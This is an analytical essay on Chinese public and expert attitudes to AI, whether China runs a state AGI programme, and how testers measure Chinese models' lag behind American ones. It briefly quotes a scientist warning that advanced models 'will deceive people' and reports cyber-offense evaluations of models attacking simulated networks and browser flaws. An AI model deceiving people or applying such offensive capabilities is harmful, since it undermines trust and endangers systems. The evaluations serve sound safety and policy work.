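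Half of these elite Chinese students thought AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, and a third disagreed. In a comparable poll, 67 per cent of American adults thought it at least moderately likely. If both polls are roughly right, the students like AI more than the American public does but are less likely to expect it to surpass human intelligence, so their enthusiasm is a poor guide to their expectations.

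Although the students were optimistic, some 85 per cent wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61 per cent said AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. A six-month pause on large AI systems had the support of 35 per cent, though more opposed it. The students also worried more than American adults about AI's effects on their daily lives. About half reported little or no worry, compared with 72 per cent of American adults.

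It is difficult to know how honestly the students answered. They replied through private campus forums and gave their WeChat identities to collect a small payment. Corvino and Li thought this might have affected answers to the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States, where the popular answers matched government policy. They considered most of the other questions apolitical. But praise for AI is also political in China. The Star reports that censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and that state media have compared people worried about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddites. China also has no independent trade unions, and in the West such unions have been among AI's loudest critics.

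There are more ordinary explanations too. Chinese companies have put free AI tools into shopping and mapping apps that people already use, so the benefits are easy to see. Many Chinese people have also watched new technology make their families much richer within a lifetime.

The essay in Asterisk argues that the enthusiasm in the polls is really fear. It mainly compares the present with the 1990s, when China restructured its state-owned companies and more than 24 million workers lost their jobs. People learned that the state would not wait for those who fell behind. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the result a "last bus" mentality, the belief that anyone who misses the current opportunity will not get another. The last bus was once learning English, then coding, and now it is AI. In one survey, 95 per cent of Chinese respondents were willing to accept AI, while 49 per cent thought it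 would replace jobs. Someone who rushes to learn AI because they expect it to take over office work may well tell a pollster that it is beneficial.

This is a good reason to be careful with questions about "trust" or "acceptance". It applies less to questions that asked directly whether AI does more good than harm, since a frightened person could have said no. The essay does not deny that some of the enthusiasm is genuine, but argues that the polls cannot measure how much.

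The differences among AI researchers are much smaller than those among students or the general public. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked what high-level machine intelligence would mean for humanity in the long run. Respondents who had studied in Asia were slightly more hopeful, giving a median probability of 15 per cent to an extremely good outcome and 30 per cent to a fairly good one, compared with North American medians of 10 and 25 per cent. Both groups gave 5 per cent to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. But on questions specifically about human extinction, the Asian group was more worried, with a median of 10 per cent compared with 5 per cent for the North American group.

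Zeng and Sun found the same mixture of support and concern in China. Seventy-seven per cent of their participants thought strong AI should be developed, and 68 per cent thought it would pose an existential risk. Both figures were slightly higher among those with academic honours, at 79 and 72 per cent. Many participants must have held both views, so a survey that asked only about development would have made them seem more optimistic than they were.

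Some of China's most senior scientists are openly worried about AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Andrew Yao warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and calling for attention to existential risks. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, has an interest in finding such statements. But Yao and Zeng are not marginal figures, since both help to lead China's AI safety institute, which opened in June 2025. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (February 2026) carried an interview in which Zeng explained why safety should come first. The interviewer was a commentator for the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, so officials evidently tolerated this kind of caution.

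### Whether a Chinese company will take the lead

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu held the AGI-Next conference in Beijing. The speakers included senior figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent, though DeepSeek did not attend. The moderator asked a panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company in three to five years would be Chinese.

Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, called this "a dangerous question" and said that one was not supposed to pour cold water on such an occasion. Pressed for a number, he said 20 per cent, and added that even this was very optimistic. This is the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Liu, in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, gives his answer as "below 20 percent". In both versions, Lin meant 20 per cent as something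 close to an upper limit.

Lin's main reason was computing power. He estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much as China, and said American companies put a huge amount of theirs into research on the next generation of models. Alibaba used most of its own just to serve existing customers. Lin saw some hope in this shortage because it forces Chinese engineers to design software and hardware together more carefully, and might one day lead them to design a model and its chip as a single project. He also thought younger Chinese researchers were more willing to take risks.

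Zhipu's Tang Jie gave no number, but his talk was if anything gloomier. He said the gap "might still be widening", even though Chinese companies had released so many good open models that some people thought they had passed the Americans. His reason was that the best American models are closed, so comparing open models overstates China's position. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reports that the speakers shared this concern about the gap with the top American models, even as they celebrated a strong year for Chinese open models.

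Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Tencent, disagreed. He thought the chance of a Chinese company leading was "actually quite high" because China had repeatedly copied foreign technology quickly and then improved on it, as with electric vehicles. To lead, he said, China would need to make its own advanced lithography machines, find more business customers willing to pay for software, and produce more people ready to bet on unproven ideas. In his view, Chinese researchers are very good at problems already shown to be solvable but tend to avoid others. The fourth panellist, Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, expected China to do well in consumer products and did not give odds on overall leadership.

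These were the views of a few panelists, who had reasons to slant what they said. A developer who wants more chips and money benefits from making the Americans look hard to catch, and the moderator closed the panel by calling for more of both. But Zhipu had just sold shares to the public, which gave Tang a reason to sound confident, so his statement that the gap might be growing is more persuasive.

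Lin's estimate of a one in five chance could still alarm an American official who believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently. But Lin was talking about which company would lead in a few years, and a company could lead without having built AGI. His estimate was also a personal guess, and no American counterpart answered the same question, so it cannot show whether Chinese experts are more or less confident of winning than American ones.

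The conference shows that a person can expect rapid progress without expecting to win. Tang told the audience that a new and more efficient way of building intelligent systems would "definitely emerge" in 2026. He hoped that Zhipu would be the company to find it, but said that it might not be.

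## From what Chinese scientists say to what China is thought to intend

Much of the published case that China is pursuing AGI rests on what Chinese scientists have said and written. One example comes from Gao Wen, who runs Pengcheng Laboratory, a state-backed research centre in Shenzhen. According to *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), he has said that AI is at a critical stage on the way to "strong" AI and that China's AI will be at a world-leading level by 2030. An American analyst might conclude from this that China threatens to reach AGI first. That conclusion takes four steps, and each needs its own evidence.

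| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A scientist predicts AGI | The original wording, and what the scientist means by the term |
| The prediction reveals what the state intends | A decision by officials who control money, such as a target or an order that names AGI |
| The intention has become a programme | A budget, staff, computing power and someone in charge |
| The programme threatens the United States | Signs that it could succeed, and that Beijing could use the result before others had an answer |

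A government may share its scientists' hopes but not fund their work, and a programme it does fund may fail. In its 2024 chapter on emerging technologies, the USCC quoted CSET researchers who had studied China's "guidance funds", which combine state and private money to support favoured industries. Most of the funds fell short of their goals.

Gao's statement fails at the second step. He gave no date for strong AI, and his 2030 date matches the one the State Council's 2017 plan sets for AI as a whole. He may have been repeating official policy. If so, an analyst who cited both Gao and the plan would be counting the same evidence twice.

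### Scientists, institutes and leaders

Hannas and colleagues wrote their study for CSET in July 2022 to find out who in China was working towards general AI. Hannas had been the CIA's senior expert on Chinese open sources. The team described about 30 organisations working on conventional machine learning, brain-inspired AI or brain-computer interfaces. It picked them for their professional standing, achievements, published research and stated intentions.

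Hannas and colleagues used "general AI" to mean broadly capable software that can work by itself in unfamiliar situations. They avoided the term AGI where they could, because Americans associate it with human-level intelligence. They read the ambiguous Chinese term as a general kind of AI that need not resemble a human mind, because the word for "general" comes before "artificial intelligence". They called whether Chinese research would reach human level "irrelevant", because they expected the effects on China's power to be similar either way. They did not present the study as proof that China seeks human-level AI.

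The study quotes eleven leading scientists, whose views differ a lot. Huang Tiejun of Peking University welcomed artificial superintelligence as the future. Two specialists in brain-computer interfaces looked forward to combining people with machines. Zeng Yi said that some general ability might make AI systems more robust. That counts as support for general AI as the team defines it, but it is much weaker than a call for AGI.

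The team also surveyed two groups of Chinese AI researchers in 2020, generalists and specialists in brain-inspired AI. Almost three-quarters thought brain-inspired AI would lead to AGI. The generalists split evenly over whether AGI would arrive within five to ten years or take longer, while the specialists leaned towards more than ten years. Hannas and colleagues called these results "indeterminate", but thought it hard to deny that Chinese scientists were contemplating AGI arriving fairly soon.

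They looked separately at the attitude of China's leaders, which they treated as the ultimate test. Only three of about 70 Politburo study sessions since 2012 had dealt with a specific technology, one of them AI. A state institute listed 13 occasions between 2018 and 2020 on which Xi Jinping had publicly supported AI. In 2016 Xi also praised connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain, for its value to medicine and "intelligent technology". The team also suggested a motive, that the Party may need advanced AI to keep control at home.

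The remarks the team quotes are good evidence that Xi cares about AI, but none of them mentions general AI. The best official support is still the 2017 plan, which includes general AI among its research topics.

The team's account of Xiamen University shows how an interest in AGI can start to look like a programme. A worldwide survey had dropped the university from its list of AGI projects, and Hannas and colleagues searched for signs that the work had resumed. They found a revived AI institute, joint research with companies interested in AGI, new papers on the subject, and a professor who had called one technical problem the key to AGI. They did not find an active AGI programme, but wrote that this was "likely a distinction without a difference". The difference would matter a great deal to a government deciding how to respond, because a professor's interest in AGI does not mean there is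 a budget or a deadline.

### The 850 papers

In July 2023 CSET published a second study, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, in which Hannas and three co-authors checked the scientists' claims against their published work. They collected the papers in stages:

1. They listed a dozen areas of research that might help AI become more general, such as common sense, memory, planning and learning from few examples.
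2. They searched academic databases and the internet for these topics in Chinese and English, and retrieved about 500 papers from 2018 to 2022.
3. They scored the papers. An expert's approval was worth two points, while a well-regarded journal, national funding, frequent citation and frequent downloads were worth one each. When a paper had at least three points, they looked for other work by the same people.
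4. They searched again using grant codes, conference proceedings and the names of leading scientists from CSET's earlier research. After removing papers that they considered irrelevant, they had 850.

CSET classed all 850 papers as research on the "precursors" of AGI. Only 61 of them, about 7 per cent, discussed AGI itself rather than a particular problem or ability. The study cannot show what share of all Chinese AI research bears on AGI, because the team excluded thousands of papers on subjects such as self-driving cars, drones and face recognition. The team noted that such routine applications far outnumbered the papers it was looking for.

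CSET judged China's claims to be "genuine" partly because Chinese scientists were working on every topic on the list. They published in leading international venues and credible Chinese journals, and the team thought their papers explored the problems in some depth. More than 2,000 people had contributed. CSET had earlier singled out 20 organisations for their public interest in AGI, and 17 of them appeared in the collection. Those 17 had an average of 25 papers each, compared with about four across all the Chinese institutions.

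This is convincing evidence that many of the scientists mean what they say, since two thousand people would not write technical papers on reasoning and memory as a bluff. But the match with the earlier list is partly circular, because CSET used names from its earlier research to find some of the papers.

A bigger problem is that CSET did not run the same search on any other country. The search covered computer vision, robot navigation and learning from few examples, which researchers study worldwide. It also included ordinary machine-learning papers if they aimed at a human mental skill, whether or not they drew on brain science. The same method would probably find hundreds of AGI "precursor" papers from Britain or Canada, and few people would conclude that either government had an AGI programme.

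CSET acknowledged several limits to its study. Outsiders cannot reproduce its choice of papers, which depended on expert opinion. China might keep its most strategic research out of journals, in which case the study would understate China's effort. Imitating human thought also might not be the quickest or most likely way to reach AGI.

The claim became stronger when CSET condensed the study. The full study's main finding is that China is "actively researching general AI". The one-page *Summary of “China’s Cognitive AI Research”* says that China is moving towards broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy" and that its scholars are working "under a mandate" to gain a first-mover advantage. A collection of scientific papers cannot establish that such a policy or mandate exists. State grants did pay for some of the work, but the grants for brain-related AI that Hannas and colleagues found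 for 2018 and 2019 averaged less than $120,000 each. Local funds usually supplemented them.

### Zhu Songchun and the brain-inspired route

Of the Chinese scientists, Zhu Songchun comes closest to linking personal ambition with state backing. He ran a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 18 years before returning to China in 2020 to lead the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The city agreed to fund it, according to VnExpress' *‘I have to do it’*. Hannas and colleagues describe it as the first state AI facility to have AGI in its name. The institute planned to employ a thousand researchers, and in October 2022 it became the host of China's only national key laboratory for general AI.

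In a separate profile published in May 2023, CSET reported that the institute had recruited about 30 leading scientists who had studied at American and British universities. Several had trained under US government programmes. The institute had also chosen not to build very large language models like those of OpenAI and Google.

Zhu calls his alternative "small data, big task". Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text. Zhu wants an agent that learns from far less data but can perceive, reason, make decisions and cooperate with others, while respecting human emotions and moral ideas. His institute looks to research on the brain and human thought for ways to build such an agent.

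Brain-inspired AI includes very different kinds of work. Some Chinese laboratories map the connections in animal brains, hoping to reproduce them on a computer. Others design chips that imitate neurons, or write software based on a general idea from psychology. Hannas and colleagues report that a research park in Shanghai, opened in 2018 with the city's support, had a budget of $1.5 billion for brain-inspired AI. The park bred cloned monkeys so that differences between individual animals would not affect the results.

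Like embodied AI, brain-inspired research might need far fewer advanced chips than large language models, so a successful project would also be harder to spot. But the method is still unproven, and the Chinese developers closest to the American frontier build large language models.

In March 2023 Zhu asked the state to do much more. At the annual meeting of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body of which he is a member, he proposed that China give AGI the status of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era effort that produced China's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* (2023) reports that he compared AGI's influence to that of an "atomic bomb" in information technology.

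This was a request from an adviser whose own institute stood to benefit, though an American could easily mistake it for an announcement of a Chinese Manhattan Project. He would have had little reason to make the request if AGI already had that status. He also does not seem to have got everything he wanted. In a speech at Peking University in January 2025, translated in CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he was still arguing that China should explore several routes to general AI at once, and objecting to the concentration on language models that need vast amounts of data and computing power.

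Zhu's institute is therefore evidence that the state funds AGI research, but not that it has organised a national programme.

### The USCC's evidence and Garrison Lovely's criticism

When the USCC called for an American AGI programme in November 2024, Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence and published his findings the same day in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the US race to build it, and concluded that nothing in the report supported Helberg's claim.

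The commissioners wrote at length about Chinese AI in general. Their technology chapter described 2017, when Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best Go player, as the country's "Sputnik moment". The State Council issued its AI plan two months after the match. The commissioners cited an estimate that state-led investment in semiconductors had exceeded $150 billion since 2014, before a new fund raised another $47.5 billion. They also mentioned China's target of increasing national computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025, and Project 596, the national effort that gave China the atomic bomb in 1964.

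All this is relevant to whether Beijing wants to lead in AI and can mobilise money for technology, but it has little bearing on AGI, because a country would want chips and computing power for almost any use of AI. Some of the commissioners' evidence even points the other way, since they quoted two analysts, Paul Triolo and Kendra Schaefer, who thought Chinese companies could not realistically collect advanced chips on the scale of the leading American developers.

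Lovely's other arguments are weaker. He compared the 2017 plan's target for the size of China's AI industry in 2030, which he put at about $190 billion, with a commercial forecast of $155 billion for China's market. He thought this suggested ordinary industrial growth, since AGI would presumably transform the economy. That is a fair point about the plan, but a target from 2017 is a poor guide to what officials wanted in 2024, after ChatGPT had changed many people's expectations. Lovely also pointed out that the commissioners referred to a non-existent "ChatGPT-3" and called OpenAI a model. These mistakes suggest that no specialist checked the draft, but they are not evidence about China.

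The missing evidence is harder to excuse. The commissioners had a staff, held hearings and were asking for a wartime-style programme, so they had every reason to include evidence that China was racing if they had any. CSET's two studies were already public and would have been an obvious place to start, though Lovely does not discuss them either. He added that he was not claiming China was definitely not racing.

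Helberg did not respond to Lovely's request for comment. The closest thing to a reply is an interview that Michael Kuiken and Randall Schriver gave Axios (2025) less than three months later, though neither mentioned Lovely or pointed to a Chinese AGI programme. Kuiken advised assuming that China could spring a surprise, which would justify the commission's proposal without proof of a race. This may be a good reason to prepare, but it does not support telling the public that China is racing.

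In response to Lovely, the pseudonymous writer Gwern relayed an account from Steve Hsu, a physicist who had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West. Hsu had recently met investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing and, according to Gwern, found no interest in an AI arms race. People felt a "quiet confidence" that China could catch up within a few years if the Americans discovered anything important, and nobody wanted to spend a billion dollars on training one model without clear support from the top. Hsu's reputation as a hawk makes this more believable, but it is a second-hand account of private conversations in 2024. Officials who planned to catch up later could also start a programme whenever they saw something worth copying.

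Lovely compared the commission's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. It turned out that the Soviets had four long-range missiles when the Americans had dozens. In its 2023 study, CSET used the same episode to warn that false assumptions can grow when countries hide their research, and urged the American and Chinese governments to keep scientific work visible to each other.

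### Other reasons to predict AGI

Scientists and companies may predict AGI for reasons that have little to do with government plans, most obviously money. Zhu's comparison with the atomic bomb was part of a request for state support, and researchers who tell officials that AGI is decades away will probably get less support.

Companies also have products to promote. Hannas and colleagues report that in 2021 Tencent's developers described a program that played computer games as a "seed" for general AI. The same year, Alibaba's research arm announced a model with "nascent cognitive and creative abilities" and said it wanted to build the world's leading AGI model. Such statements may be sincere, but a company would have reason to make them even without a serious plan to build AGI.

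The Chinese term for general AI is ambiguous, which can also make a modest claim sound bolder in translation. When Tan Tieniu, a former deputy director of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called the leap from narrow to general AI an "inevitable trend", he may have meant only that AI would become more versatile, which has since happened.

Some of the Chinese talk about AGI comes from America. *Topology of "China AI"* is an interview with "H", an engineer at one of China's largest technology companies. H reads X every morning, joins debates on LessWrong, an online forum where people have discussed AGI for years, and uses English more than he did as a student in California. If an engineer like H says that AGI is near, he may have picked up the idea from the same websites as his American counterparts. His view would then be weak evidence of a separate Chinese judgment, and even weaker evidence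 of what the Party thinks. But H is only one engineer, and an imported belief can still affect what people build.

American readers also bring their own assumptions. Intelligence analysts call it "mirror-imaging" when someone wrongly assumes that a rival thinks and plans as their own side does. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got it first would dominate for good. Someone who believes all three will naturally assume that a Chinese official who expects AGI must be racing to get it. But an official who expected AGI to arrive gradually, or to be easy to copy, might be content to wait.

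China's 2017 plan uses the phrase "first-mover advantage", so Americans did not invent the idea that Beijing wants one. Hannas and colleagues go further and write that in AI the phrase implies an ever-widening gap between China and everyone else, because AI could produce better versions of itself. The plan's drafters may have meant that, or they may have meant the ordinary advantage of entering a market early.

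It can be reasonable to infer a state's intentions from what its companies do. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee published a finding that China distributes open-weight models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries more dependent on it. The inference is supported here by official Chinese policy on open-weight models. But competition may also be part of the explanation. David Lin's *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026) describes the brutal competition among Chinese AI companies, and companies fighting for customers might give away their models whatever Beijing wanted.

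### What outsiders have missed

Dismissing Chinese statements can be a mistake too. Hannas and colleagues had followed Chinese AI for years, but admitted that they had overlooked Wuhan. Three of the 20 institutions that published the most AI papers in Chinese journals in 2020 were in the city. Two Wuhan researchers had won state grants of $10.2 million and $2.8 million for brain research, many times the usual amount, but the team had dismissed them as oddities. They also missed the opening of a large AI computing centre there in May 2021. That month Huawei, a local development zone and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation announced that they would build a "general AI" platform in Wuhan.

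CSET later returned to the city to study a test of embodied AI. Scientists in Beijing had proposed embodied AI as a path to AGI as early as 2021, and there were plans to extend the project nationwide. CSET noted that the test, like DeepSeek's early work, had attracted no attention abroad.

DeepSeek is the more persuasive example because its reasoning model did come as a surprise. People who had dismissed its founder's talk of AGI as publicity had less reason to watch the company before the model appeared. But DeepSeek did not depend on state money, so this does not show that believing its founder would have revealed anything about the state. The best response to such a statement is to examine what the speaker's laboratory is doing.

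Hannas and colleagues wanted the United States to do this systematically, with a permanent team of eleven linguists, analysts and engineers. Their list of signs to watch for included expressions of intent, larger budgets, concentrations of computing power and the disappearance of important researchers from public view. Some of these signs should change an analyst's mind much more than others.

### An illustrative example

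To illustrate the reasoning with made-up numbers, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China has a state AGI programme. This is like imagining 100 possible Chinas, of which 20 have a programme and 80 do not.

The analyst then reads that Chinese scientists are optimistic about AGI. The probability of such statements would be 0.9 if China had a programme and 0.6 if it did not. They would therefore appear in 18 of the 20 Chinas that have a programme and 48 of the 80 that do not. Since 18 of these 66 Chinas have a programme, the statements raise the analyst's estimate only a little, from 20 per cent to about 27 per cent.

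Suppose the analyst instead learns that the state has pooled scarce computing power and given it to one AGI developer. The probability of this might be 0.6 if China has a programme and only 0.05 if it doesn't. It would then happen in 12 of the 20 Chinas with a programme and 4 of the 80 without one, so the estimated probability of a programme would rise to 12 out of 16, or 75 per cent.

| Evidence | Probability with a programme | Probability without one | New estimate, starting from 20% |
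|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic statements by scientists | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| Computing power pooled for one AGI developer | 0.6 | 0.05 | 75% |
| A computing network for general use | 0.7 | 0.5 | 26% |
| A search that finds no pooling for AGI | 0.4 | 0.95 | 10% |

The third row resembles the national computing network that China is building. The USCC described that network as a way to widen access to computing power for many kinds of user, so it is hardly better evidence of an AGI programme than the scientists' optimism.

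If the analyst had both the statements and the pooling for AGI, the estimate would be about 82 per cent, provided the two were independent signs of a programme. Independence matters even more with many similar statements. Treating eleven optimistic scientists as eleven independent signs would raise the estimate from 20 per cent to about 96 per cent, even though the analyst had learned nothing about budgets or chips. But scientists read the same official plans, compete for the same grants and follow the same American debates, so the eleventh statement adds very little to the first ten.

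The last row shows the estimate if an analyst looks for pooled computing power and finds none. It falls by half, to about 10 per cent, because a programme would probably have left this sign. This assumes that the programme is built around large language models. If China were betting on Zhu's approach, it might need far less computing power, and the chance of seeing it pooled might be 0.2 instead of 0.6. Finding none would then lower the estimate only from 20 to about 17 per cent, and the analyst would have to look for other signs, such as where money and researchers were going.

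## How analysts estimate China's distance from the frontier

How fast the United States should develop AI, and how much danger it should accept, depends partly on how fast China is moving. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, CSET researchers who had both worked for the CIA, called this the "calibration problem" in *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). American developers can spend months testing a new model if China is two years behind, but the same delay might lose them the lead if China is only two months behind. Hannas and Chang told senators that the government could not know how close China was, because nobody was tracking Chinese AI well enough.

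By one estimate, the United States had fewer than 100 analysts with the language skills to follow Chinese science and technology, while China employed about 100,000 people to monitor foreign science. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the Chinese staff follow the whole world and the American figure counts only specialists on China. But even a tenth of the Chinese staff would outnumber the American analysts by a hundred to one.

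Hannas and Chang also thought the intelligence agencies undervalued public information. In 2013 a commission set up by Congress found that the agencies mostly ignored their rivals' non-military research and made poor use of published sources because they preferred classified ones. Hannas and Chang said neither problem had improved. The agencies treated open sources as an aid to secret intelligence, although officials in both countries credit open sources with about 85 per cent of what they learn about foreign science.

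As a remedy, Hannas and Chang proposed a national centre inside the government to monitor rivals' AI through open sources. House and Senate committees had liked the idea but found it hard to decide which agency should run the centre. Hannas and Chang had spent much of their careers on this kind of work, so their support for expanding it is unsurprising. The centre would have trouble tracking current development, because companies publish papers and finished models but seldom reveal what they are training.

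Measurement has improved a lot since 2023, at least for publicly available models. Government testers in Washington and London now examine the leading Chinese models within weeks of release. They still disagree with one another, and with the developers, about how far behind those models are.

### Turning test scores into months

To estimate the capability gap, analysts usually give models from both countries the same tests and compare release dates. If an American company releases a model in January that scores 70 on a test, and a Chinese company releases one with the same score in September, the gap is eight months.

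But the American company may have finished its model the previous September and kept it back for four months to test it or use it privately. If the Chinese company released its own model as soon as it was ready, it was really twelve months behind. A Chinese delay would have the opposite effect:

**true lag = gap between releases + American delay − Chinese delay**

Outsiders can see the gap between releases, but they usually have to guess at both delays.

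Another difficulty is that two models rarely get the same score. The pseudonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to deal with this. Suppose American models score 60 in January and 70 in June, and a Chinese model scores 65 in December. Counting from the January model gives a gap of eleven months, which is too long because the Chinese model is better than that one. Counting from the June model gives six months, which is too short because the Chinese model has not matched it. A line drawn between the two American scores reaches 65 in mid-March, which gives a gap of about eight and a half months. scaling01 prefers this last method, with smooth trend lines fitted to many models.

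All three methods measure how long ago American models were at China's current level, not how long China will take to reach the current American level. If a Chinese model is 8 points behind and American models have been gaining 12 points a year, the gap is eight months. If Chinese models gain only 8 points a year, they will need twelve months to reach today's American score, and American models will have improved further by then.

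A gap can also look small in months but large in ability. The research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. Epoch AI also found that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take almost seven months. The four-month and 8-point gaps could both be right if the leading models had recently improved sharply. A follower that had just matched the previous best model would then be only a few months behind but score far below the new one.

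### How the Commerce Department tests Chinese models

At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in May 2026, Elissa Slotkin and Emil Michael both estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind the United States, but neither explained where the estimate came from. Slotkin introduced hers with "as I understand it" and mentioned a recent classified briefing on the AI race. Michael said the American lead depended on chips, power, innovation and capital.

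The Commerce Department has published its methods. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier and the most capable Chinese model the centre had tested.

CAISI borrowed its method from school exams. Examiners who want to compare students have to allow for the difficulty of the questions each of them answered. CAISI therefore estimated an ability score for each AI model and a difficulty score for each task, using this formula:

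**probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))**

CAISI converted the results to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving any given task. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

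To express the gap in ability as a number of months, CAISI fitted trend lines through the best publicly released models from each country. It used results from 35 models on 16 sets of tests. The results for DeepSeek V4 covered nine of those sets.

| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 44% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
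| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 46% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |

The mathematics results alone suggest that China had almost caught up, while the hacking results suggest that it was far behind, so the overall estimate depends on how testers weight the subjects. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, so the single hacking test counted three times as much as each mathematics test. The average gap across the nine tests is 14 percentage points, but averaging within each field first raises it to 20. Weighting by field is a reasonable choice, since otherwise a tester could shrink the gap by adding more mathematics exams. However the fields are weighted, a single ability score cannot show that a model is excellent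 at one subject and poor at another.

DeepSeek's own results put the model much closer to the frontier. CAISI noted that on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. In its technical paper, DeepSeek wrote that V4 trailed the best models by about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Estimates of V4's lag therefore ranged from two to eight months, depending on who made them and which tests they used.

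CAISI's figure is probably the most reliable of these. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and two of them, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 it used, are not public. This makes it much harder for developers to train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's result on one science test to check that it was running the model properly. However, outsiders cannot repeat the private tests, and CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments.

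Michael told senators that the American lead "had increased by a few months" in the latest Commerce Department evaluation. Less than three weeks earlier, CAISI had published its assessment of DeepSeek V4, in which it estimated a lead of roughly eight months but did not say that the lead had grown. Michael may have been relying on unpublished results or on his own reading of the trend lines.

CAISI's other reports suggest that analysts have to watch several Chinese companies. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. Two months later, it rated a model from Moonshot as the most capable in China. By April 2026, DeepSeek again had the most capable Chinese model, V4, which was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, so DeepSeek's cost disadvantage had largely gone. In July, CAISI (2026)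 judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had probably been the best open-weight model in the world when it was released, though it was still behind the American frontier.

### Other estimates from 2026

Epoch AI's longer record is fairly consistent with CAISI's figure. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. That range is a good reason not to treat any single reading as a trend.

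Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its tests for most of 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months.

The gap also depended on the type of test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill. It was nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI trusted the second result less because it had fewer simulations of this kind. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, since it had not tried to get the best performance out of them.

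Giving each model the same amount of text to work with also does not account for differences in price. One long run of the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the Chinese model for the price of one with the American model. The extra attempts would help with a step the Chinese model managed occasionally, but not with one it could never manage.

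AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would soon match the big advances seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. By September, Zhipu's newest model had apparently caught up with Mythos Preview, a lag within AISI's range.

The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 16 July shows how quickly opinion can shift because of a few tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the next day that Kimi had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Kimi also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader comparison, and cost 40 per cent less. Many American officials had been reassured by the estimate that China was 6 to 12 months behind.

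A week later the British and American testers published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the same simulated network, Kimi reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. They also asked the models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, but Kimi never did. Still, Kimi was clearly better than GLM-5.2, and it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts.

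Both accounts of Kimi could be accurate, because building websites and breaking into networks are different skills. The coding result is more relevant to an official worried about American software companies losing customers, and the hacking result is more relevant to one worried about cyberattacks.

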